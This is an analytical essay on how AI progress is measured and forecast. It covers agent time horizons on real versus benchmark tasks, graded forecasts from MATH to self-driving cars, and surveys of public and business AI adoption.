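Ramez Naam used the figures from OpenAI, and similar ones from Google, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He calculated that the 80% horizon expected from the models' benchmark scores was 33 times the horizon on the company's own work at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google. He also estimated that the best model on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

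A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates also gives a figure similar to twelve minutes, though that may sound implausibly short for agents that finish almost half of three-hour tasks. The table below comes from drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups.

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
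|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are very uncertain, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones used to draw it. On METR's tasks, success rises steeply as tasks get shorter, but at OpenAI it seems to rise slowly. An agent can therefore do fairly well on long tasks and still have a short 80% horizon, because it fails too many short ones.

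The table also bears on Naam's second claim, that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly than the charts predict. He was describing the 80% horizon between June and October. In the table, that horizon grew by only about 30% from March to October, which supports him. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, faster than METR's original seven-month trend, so agents were improving quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

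The first of three replies Naam lists to his argument is that the ECI, the index he used to predict horizons, may not be the best measure. A model can lead on that index without leading at software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164, but on software alone Fable leads 167 to 164. Converting Astra's overall score into hours of software work would therefore count its strength in mathematics as software ability.

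The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y...* makes a more basic objection to such conversions, arguing that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better but not how many times better. If so, any figure in hours depends on the tasks used for the conversion. This matters most for the estimate of 26.7 hours, because METR had called its own estimates unreliable above 16 hours. The 33-fold gap is more reliable because it implies a predicted horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, which is below that limit.

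Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's smaller ratios already adjust for differences between models, which cuts OpenAI's gap from 133 to 33. But models with the same index score can still differ a lot in real work, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch's tasks, so Anthropic's agents may have a longer horizon than this method suggests.

Anthropic has not published comparable data. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of the work of developing the company's AI in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate doesn't measure how often Claude would have succeeded alone, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

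The last reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to something it needs. METR's tasks have this problem less, because people complete most of them. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon for October would rise from 16 minutes to about 44 on the rest, which would close only a small part of a 33-fold gap. To close all of it, agents would have to finish about 80% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that were possible. They finished 35% of all tasks of that length, so more than half of those tasks would have to be impossible.

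The evidence therefore supports Naam's claim that benchmarks overstate how well agents work alone on everyday tasks. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America, and the Epoch and freelance results also support the claim. METR had already suggested in its *Research Update* (2025) that such a gap might help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour but slowed developers down on tasks of that length.

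The size of the gap is much less certain. It depends on the conversion from the index and on how steeply success rises as tasks get shorter. The finding of slower growth holds at 80% success but apparently not at 50%. Naam's larger conclusion, that the charts are wrong, goes too far if it means the progress they show isn't real. The charts describe work with complete instructions and a clear test of success. An agent with a short 80% horizon can also speed up research if people correct it, and METR thinks this has probably happened at Anthropic.

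### What fast feedback changes

AI has done much better in research where a computer can score each attempt. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which every participant had eight working hours to speed up the same program, which gave an existing model extra training. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

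This comparison avoids several problems with the earlier productivity studies. Participants could not choose an easier task or withhold one, and METR measured the result without asking them how productive they felt. But it is only a pilot on one task, and that task was unusually well suited to AI because an agent can change the program, time it, and keep the change if the program is faster.

Such feedback helps at three stages. During training, a company can let a model practise millions of problems and reward the right answers. While the agent works, it can notice a failure and try something else. Afterwards, the user can easily check whether the result is right. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* offers a similar guess, that models do better at software tasks when the tasks resemble the training data and when the model can improve its answer step by step against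 a score.

OpenAI's researchers also turned to agents for help with broken experiments. OpenAI reported in September that fewer people were asking colleagues for technical support, and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions. Researchers soon find out whether an agent's advice worked, because they can see whether the experiment runs.

GPT-6 Astra got no such signal when it misread its own experiment for Epoch. The program ran, but the conclusion was wrong. No test could have shown that the main finding came from a bad setting. A reader would have had to look at the set-up to notice. METR's researchers likewise had to read each evaluation design and decide whether they would use it. Judgments like these are slow and expensive, so a company can collect far fewer of them for training.

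A clear score isn't always enough for AI to speed up progress on a problem. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected historical records for seven problems with easily measured progress, such as compressing text and training a small language model quickly. By August 2026, progress on none of them had sped up as clearly as discoveries in security and mathematics. People had worked on these problems for years, so the easy gains may already have been found. The large advance OpenAI announced in November was on one of the seven, the matrix multiplication problem, so the record has since changed.

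Models also keep improving at work that is hard to score. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. He says that AI can be worse at them without improving more slowly, and that the usual training methods still work when checking takes longer. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% on freelance projects supports his argument. He allows that a few skills, including research taste and conceptual reasoning, may be improving more slowly than average. METR's two judgment tests were meant to detect those skills, and an agent would need them to choose its own research.

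OpenAI's researchers had similar doubts. The Rundown AI reports that those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment, complained about "AI slop", and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

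### Worth using at 46%, but not alone

Researchers use agents despite these doubts. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. People may answer such a hypothetical question loosely, but the spending is real, even if the company pays less than list price.

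A version of the earlier break-even calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and ten minutes to explain to an agent. Suppose also that a check finds every failure, and the researcher then does the task by hand. Without a check, each failure takes ten hours to fix later. The table gives the expected time in minutes, compared with 180 by hand.

| Agent's success rate | With a 10-minute check | With a 90-minute check | With no check |
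|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 155 | 235 | 460 |
| 46% | 117 | 197 | 334 |
| 79% | 58 | 138 | 136 |

At a 46% success rate, the agent saves a researcher about an hour per task if the result can be checked in ten minutes. With a check that short, delegating saves time at any success rate above 11%. If the check takes an hour and a half, as it might for the design of an experiment, delegating to the same agent wastes the researcher's time. If nobody checks the result, the task takes almost twice as long as doing it by hand. Skipping a ten-minute check makes sense only if the agent succeeds more than about 98% of the time.

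This example leaves out the price of the agent's computing time, which would raise every threshold, and the value of partly finished work, which would lower some of them. It also assumes the researcher can do something else while waiting. Running four agents at once makes good use of that time, but somebody then has to check four results.

Even the 79% success rate for monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the failures are. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but a real problem missed overnight could waste thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a large training run. The same agent may be good enough to monitor a small experiment alone, even if a large experiment still needs a person to check on it.

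## Forecasters who expected too little and forecasters who expected too much

Nobody knows yet whether people will keep their advantage in research ideas, but many older predictions about AI can be checked, because they gave a number and a date that has now passed.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered professional forecasters prize money to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that AI had already reached 50.3% by June 2022.

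The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They expected AI to score 57%, and it scored 68%. But they somewhat overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the system. Of the four benchmarks, that one comes closest to testing reliability.

The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. The result of 50.3%, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day the forecasts were for. If it had come out a day later, the best score on that date would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Even so, few people expected such a result. Steinhardt had paid another respected group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance of anything above 50.3% by then.

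Some forecasters adjusted quickly. By June 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted a year earlier (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was about as accurate. The forecasters on the original platform got MATH roughly right this time, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low.

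### From olympiad gold to a Millennium problem

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute has since scored 38 of its 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

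| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are probably related, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have made all of them. The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

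The institute now surveys a standing panel, which began with 339 experts, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In August and September 2025 it asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI published its solution to the fluid-flow problem within a year of the survey. One such event can't prove that 10% was wrong, but other groups' forecasts had been further off. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving such a problem, as Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Forecasts by 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035,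 though that question also requires a peer-reviewed publication.

The panel's forecasts for programming went out of date even faster. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

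In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, three quarters of the superforecasters expected AI to score below about 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, even in 2030. Todd reports that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was on the panel and had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above average. He had also predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the same date, and AI reached 40% a year early. He now thinks almost everyone underestimated the last 18 months of progress, superforecasters most of all.

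In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted two predictions of how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen was much closer. The institute has since concluded that several AI systems probably now match superforecasters on its own test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Results from a separate contest on Metaculus are fairly consistent with this. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

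Not every group of forecasters has expected too little. About six years after a survey of 352 AI scientists, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their predictions for 32 milestones and judged them about right overall.

### A survey that was nearly right about 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about the coming year. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the outcomes. The starting scores below include o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

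| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

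The forecasters came close on research tasks and mathematics, guessed too low on security and computer use, and guessed too high on bug fixing. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. A group of enthusiasts can therefore forecast test scores well for one year, although they chose to take part and may have followed AI more closely than most experts do.

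Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 also look more accurate than she thought. In January she named five tasks that she believed AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews progress as of 13 August. AI had done two of the easier tasks, solving the hardest olympiad problem and playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, and could probably do a third, making a simple story game. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing publishable mathematics, but was nowhere near able to do another, planning a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra felt that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if AI does one more of the easier tasks by December, it will have done four of those five and one of the harder five, which is what her probabilities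 implied. Her forecast of METR's time horizon was less accurate, and by early March she considered it clearly too low.

### Predictions that came too early

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' pay had risen by almost half in a decade. Hospitals were still training radiologists when Hinton's ten-year deadline passed in November 2026.

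Hinton was partly right about capability. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, and some matched specialists in tests. But most of these products look for a few conditions in one kind of scan, and they can do worse on images from a hospital that supplied none of their training data. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. It took up 36% of radiologists' time in a study Mousa cites, so even software that read scans perfectly would leave the work that fills the other 64%. A missed cancer is far worse than a few minutes of a radiologist's time, so hospitals have a good reason to keep a person checking. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

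Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, marks this as a miss. In October 2025 Amodei said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and some of its customers. His forecast was therefore fairly accurate for the companies nearest to the technology, but not for programmers in general, who were only starting to rely on agents that winter.

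By August 2026 the same website had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its score is a poor measure of forecasters in general. Todd is kinder to the heads of AI companies, and reckons that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

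Ryan Greenblatt has expected both too much and too little. At the start of 2025 he put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at about 25%. Progress that year was slower than he had thought it might be, and after GPT-5 came out in August he cut the figure to 15%. He also expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, but METR's latest estimate is about 110 days. By March 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he had raised the chance to just under 30%. He acknowledged that he had underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check, which he had expected to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks and now thought were about 20 times as long.

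Many well-known forecasters changed their minds at the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks when they expect human-level AI. In 2025 only one of them, Todd, moved his date earlier, but between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

A forecast that is too fast can still be one of the better ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later raised that to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, and the result depends on how they average different kinds of predictions. But an error of a few months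 is small compared with the decades by which most AI researchers misjudged the Millennium problems.

Anthropic's own forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. AI may have reached that level in mathematics, but the forecast covers most other fields too.

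### Self-driving cars and the cost of each nine

Self-driving cars impressed people for decades before the public could ride in one with nobody at the wheel. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles while they worked the pedals. They had to steer the other 50 or so miles themselves, and they could not know in advance when they would need to take over.

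Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. A critic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that Musk put full autonomy about a year away nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. When Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front seat of each car.

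The technology was improving steadily all this time. California makes companies report how often a test driver has to take over from the software. Google's cars averaged 1,244 miles between takeovers in 2015. Its successor, Waymo, averaged about 11,000 in 2018 and 29,945 in 2020. The distance grew 24-fold in five years, doubling about every 13 months. The companies had some freedom in what they counted and where they tested, so the figures are only a rough guide. But hardly anyone outside the company benefited from the improvement until October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix.

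Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software for five years, calls this work a "march of nines". In his experience, going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so does each nine after that. Waymo's figures fit this fairly well, since at its rate a tenfold improvement took a little over three and a half years. The later nines are no easier partly because failures become harder to find. A test fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day sees ten failures a day if the software fails once every 1,000 miles, but only one every hundred days if it fails once every million. Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014.

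The cost of an error determines how many nines a product needs. If a successful run is worth *B* and a failure costs *C*, running the system unattended is worthwhile only if the failure rate is below about *B*/*C*. If leaving out the driver saves $10 a ride and a serious crash costs $10 million, serious crashes must happen on fewer than one ride in a million. A car that had a serious crash once every hundred rides could still give dozens of flawless demonstrations, but it would need four more nines, which would take over 14 years at Waymo's rate. For an assistant that drafts letters, 90% reliability would be enough, because a bad draft costs perhaps ten times what a good one saves.

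Before then, companies could not make much money by having someone check the cars' driving, because a safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip and costs about as much as a taxi driver. There is almost no useful stage between driving by hand and trusting the system completely, as in the earlier example where checking took nearly as long as doing the work.

A single failure can also hurt a company far beyond the damage from the crash itself. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, struck and dragged a woman in San Francisco after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

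Waymo has now passed the threshold in the places where it operates. By February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By Waymo's own comparison, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than it estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas, though the company chooses where its cars go. Staff can advise a car remotely when it detects that it is stuck, which is much cheaper than putting a driver in every car.

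It is harder to tell whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only one or two over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The cars also still have trouble in unusual situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and later that month a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stuck at dark traffic lights.

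### Do people simply misjudge exponential growth?

Experiments show that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is around 22,000. In tasks like this, about two thirds of people often gave less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported a related error in household finance. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments, the interest rate looks like 20% a year but is about 35%, because the borrower owes less each month. Nearly all the American households they studied guessed too low on questions of this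 kind, and those with larger errors borrowed more and saved less.

This bias probably affects casual impressions of AI, but it doesn't explain the expert panel's mistake about time horizons. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by December, up from 1.5 in April, implies doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. The experts had expected exponential growth, but at the old rate. Similarly, many of the people who underestimated AI companies' revenue assumed it would grow two to three times a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. The bias also can't explain why other forecasters expected too much, since someone who underestimates exponential growth should have expected self-driving cars too late, not too early.

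Test scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is misleading at both ends. If the odds of a right answer double with each generation of models, a score that starts at 2% goes to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%. The first step adds two points and the sixth adds 17, although the underlying progress is the same. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate this when he made his low forecasts. The pattern fits the low forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores started close to the bottom. It fits MATH less well, because the score there jumped from 7% to 50% in a single result, far more than one doubling of the odds.

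People who know about the curve can expect too much. Some forecasters who overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part, but at 72% scores were already past the steepest part. Reaching 88% would have required the odds of success to rise 2.9-fold, and they rose 1.7-fold. Self-driving cars are an extreme case. A system that goes from working half the time to working 95% of the time seems almost finished, but most of the tenfold cuts it needs in its failure rate are still to come. Hinton had also seen image recognition improve very quickly just before he spoke.

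The S-curve therefore explains misses in both directions better than exponential growth does, but it doesn't predict how fast AI will improve. Greenblatt's disappointment in 2025 was about how fast time horizons grew, and a time horizon, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling at 100%.

There is direct evidence of anchoring, the habit of starting from a familiar number and adjusting too little. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that forecasts made before o3 for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score had a median below 24%, a score o3 had reached by the end of 2024. Later forecasts were much higher. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because many had not taken account of Minerva's score of 50%. The revenue question included an outdated figure from August 2024. If forecasters had applied the same growth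 to the correct figure of $6.4 billion, they would have predicted $21.8 billion instead of $16 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between their forecast and actual revenue.

Anchoring on an old score makes forecasts too low. But the forecasters who postponed their predicted dates in 2025 and moved them closer in 2026 had kept up with the latest models, and may have given them too much weight. Someone who rides in a flawless prototype car can make a similar mistake by expecting the finished car next year. Anchoring on the last model they tried can therefore make people's forecasts too low or too high, and we can predict which only if we know what the forecaster had seen.

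### Test scores and economic effects

A popular view is that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate its effects on the economy. An early analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, roughly supports this. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power, research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

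More recent forecasts have mostly been too low. Respondents to the 2025 survey came close on several benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Superforecasters on the expert panel later predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* expected the largest AI company to earn at a rate of only $38 billion a year that September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. The panel also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out to be an exception.

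Revenue is an imperfect measure of economic effect, since firms can spend heavily on AI before they gain anything from it. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The economic predictions that were far too high were mostly about AI taking over nearly all of a job, such as radiologist, programmer or taxi driver. A benchmark forecast comes true as soon as one system reaches the predicted score, even if it fails the remaining problems. But Hinton's advice would have worked only if AI could do everything hospitals need radiologists for, including the rare cases where a mistake does the most harm.

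## What the public and firms believe about AI's usefulness

Many people first found AI useful after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some employees had bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to a passage that Willison (2023) reposted.

The people who built ChatGPT were surprised by its popularity because they knew how little the model had changed. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the same basic models had been available for almost a year through its API, a service that lets programmers connect their own software to a model. His colleague John Schulman said ChatGPT did about as well as the earlier models on standard benchmarks. Schulman later told Manke, in an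 interview for the University of California, that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested ChatGPT had liked it but not raved about it. OpenAI's staff were also comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, a much stronger model that they had finished training but the public had never seen.

The main change was access. ChatGPT was free, and anyone who could type a message could use it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology" but that people reacted to them completely differently. Sam Altman had expected an outside developer to build a chatbot with the API, but nobody quite did, perhaps partly because OpenAI had long forbidden many of the more interesting uses of chatbots.

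Training also mattered. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI had therefore used people's ratings of its models' answers to train them to follow instructions. But programmers had had access to models trained this way since early 2022, so that training can't explain why the public's enthusiasm began in November. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added examples of conversation, which its staff said helped a lot. Schulman also thought ChatGPT might have been slightly above a threshold for not making things up. Measuring how much these improvements contributed would have required offering an older model in the same free chat window. Still, the API models had been nearly as good for months and had attracted far less attention, which makes this the clearest example of a jump that came mostly from access.

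### How beliefs go out of date

By 2026 the most capable systems were again ones most people had never used. In April Andrej Karpathy wrote that the gap in how people understood AI's abilities was growing. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their views too much. They laughed at its mistakes and shared videos of its voice mode getting simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

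Those failures came from an old model. Willison pointed out that people naturally expect an AI they can talk with to be the smartest one, but ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and ran on a model from that period. People who concluded that voice mode was unreliable were right, but their expectations lagged because they assumed OpenAI's other products were no better.

Few people had reason to discover the difference. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information. About one in 18 of OpenAI's weekly users paid for a subscription (more than 50 million out of over 900 million), and only a fraction of those subscribers ran coding agents.

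Paying for a better model doesn't always help, because the benefit depends on the task. Karpathy called the best models' abilities "peaky", with the largest gains in technical fields such as programming and mathematics. He attributed this partly to the automatic checks available in those fields (Vaughan, 2026, *The AI Capability Gap*). Someone who pays $200 a month and asks for recipes may notice little improvement.

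Karpathy was describing people he saw online, so his remarks can't show how common each cause is. Curl and METR's first trial show that old failures can shape people's views long after the tools have changed. A better test would be to give a random group of casual users a current agent for a month, then ask them and a comparison group to predict which tasks on a list it could do. Researchers could then have the agent try the tasks and see which group's predictions were more accurate. They might find that regular use makes people overconfident, as it may have done for the developers in METR's trial.

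### Disliking AI and underrating it

Most surveys of the public measure opinions other than how useful people think AI is, such as whether they think it will be good for society. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) separates "doubters", who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots, from "resisters", who understand it and reject it. Both groups might tell a pollster they oppose AI, but only the doubters underestimate what it can do.

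The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the public expected less of the technology, because 64% of the public also thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. People who believed AI would remain useless would be unlikely to expect it to replace so many workers, unless they thought employers would use it even if it worked badly.

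Managers and employees disagree about jobs as well. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees, surveyed only in the United States, expected a 0.5% increase. Both groups may rate the tools equally highly and disagree only about how their firms will use them.

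### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares them with a McKinsey survey and with payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. The British statistics office, the ONS, quotes an estimate for individual workers.

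| Group | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Kent Applied) | autumn 2026 | any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more staff (Willison) | autumn 2026 | the same | 40.7% |
| US workers (ONS) | early 2026 | generative AI in their own job | 43% |
| Ramp's business customers (Benaich) | September 2026 | paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
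| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | winter 2025–26 | an executive says the firm uses AI | 69% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey (Benaich) | May–June 2026 | regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

These figures can all be right. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less than large ones do, so the share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of workers employed by those firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers. McKinsey's figure is high partly because 36% of its respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

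Changing a survey question can also create a jump. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which may affect the figures again.

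The old question had also produced a false alarm that large American companies were starting to retreat from AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which their use seemed to fall from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Under the new question, use at companies of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

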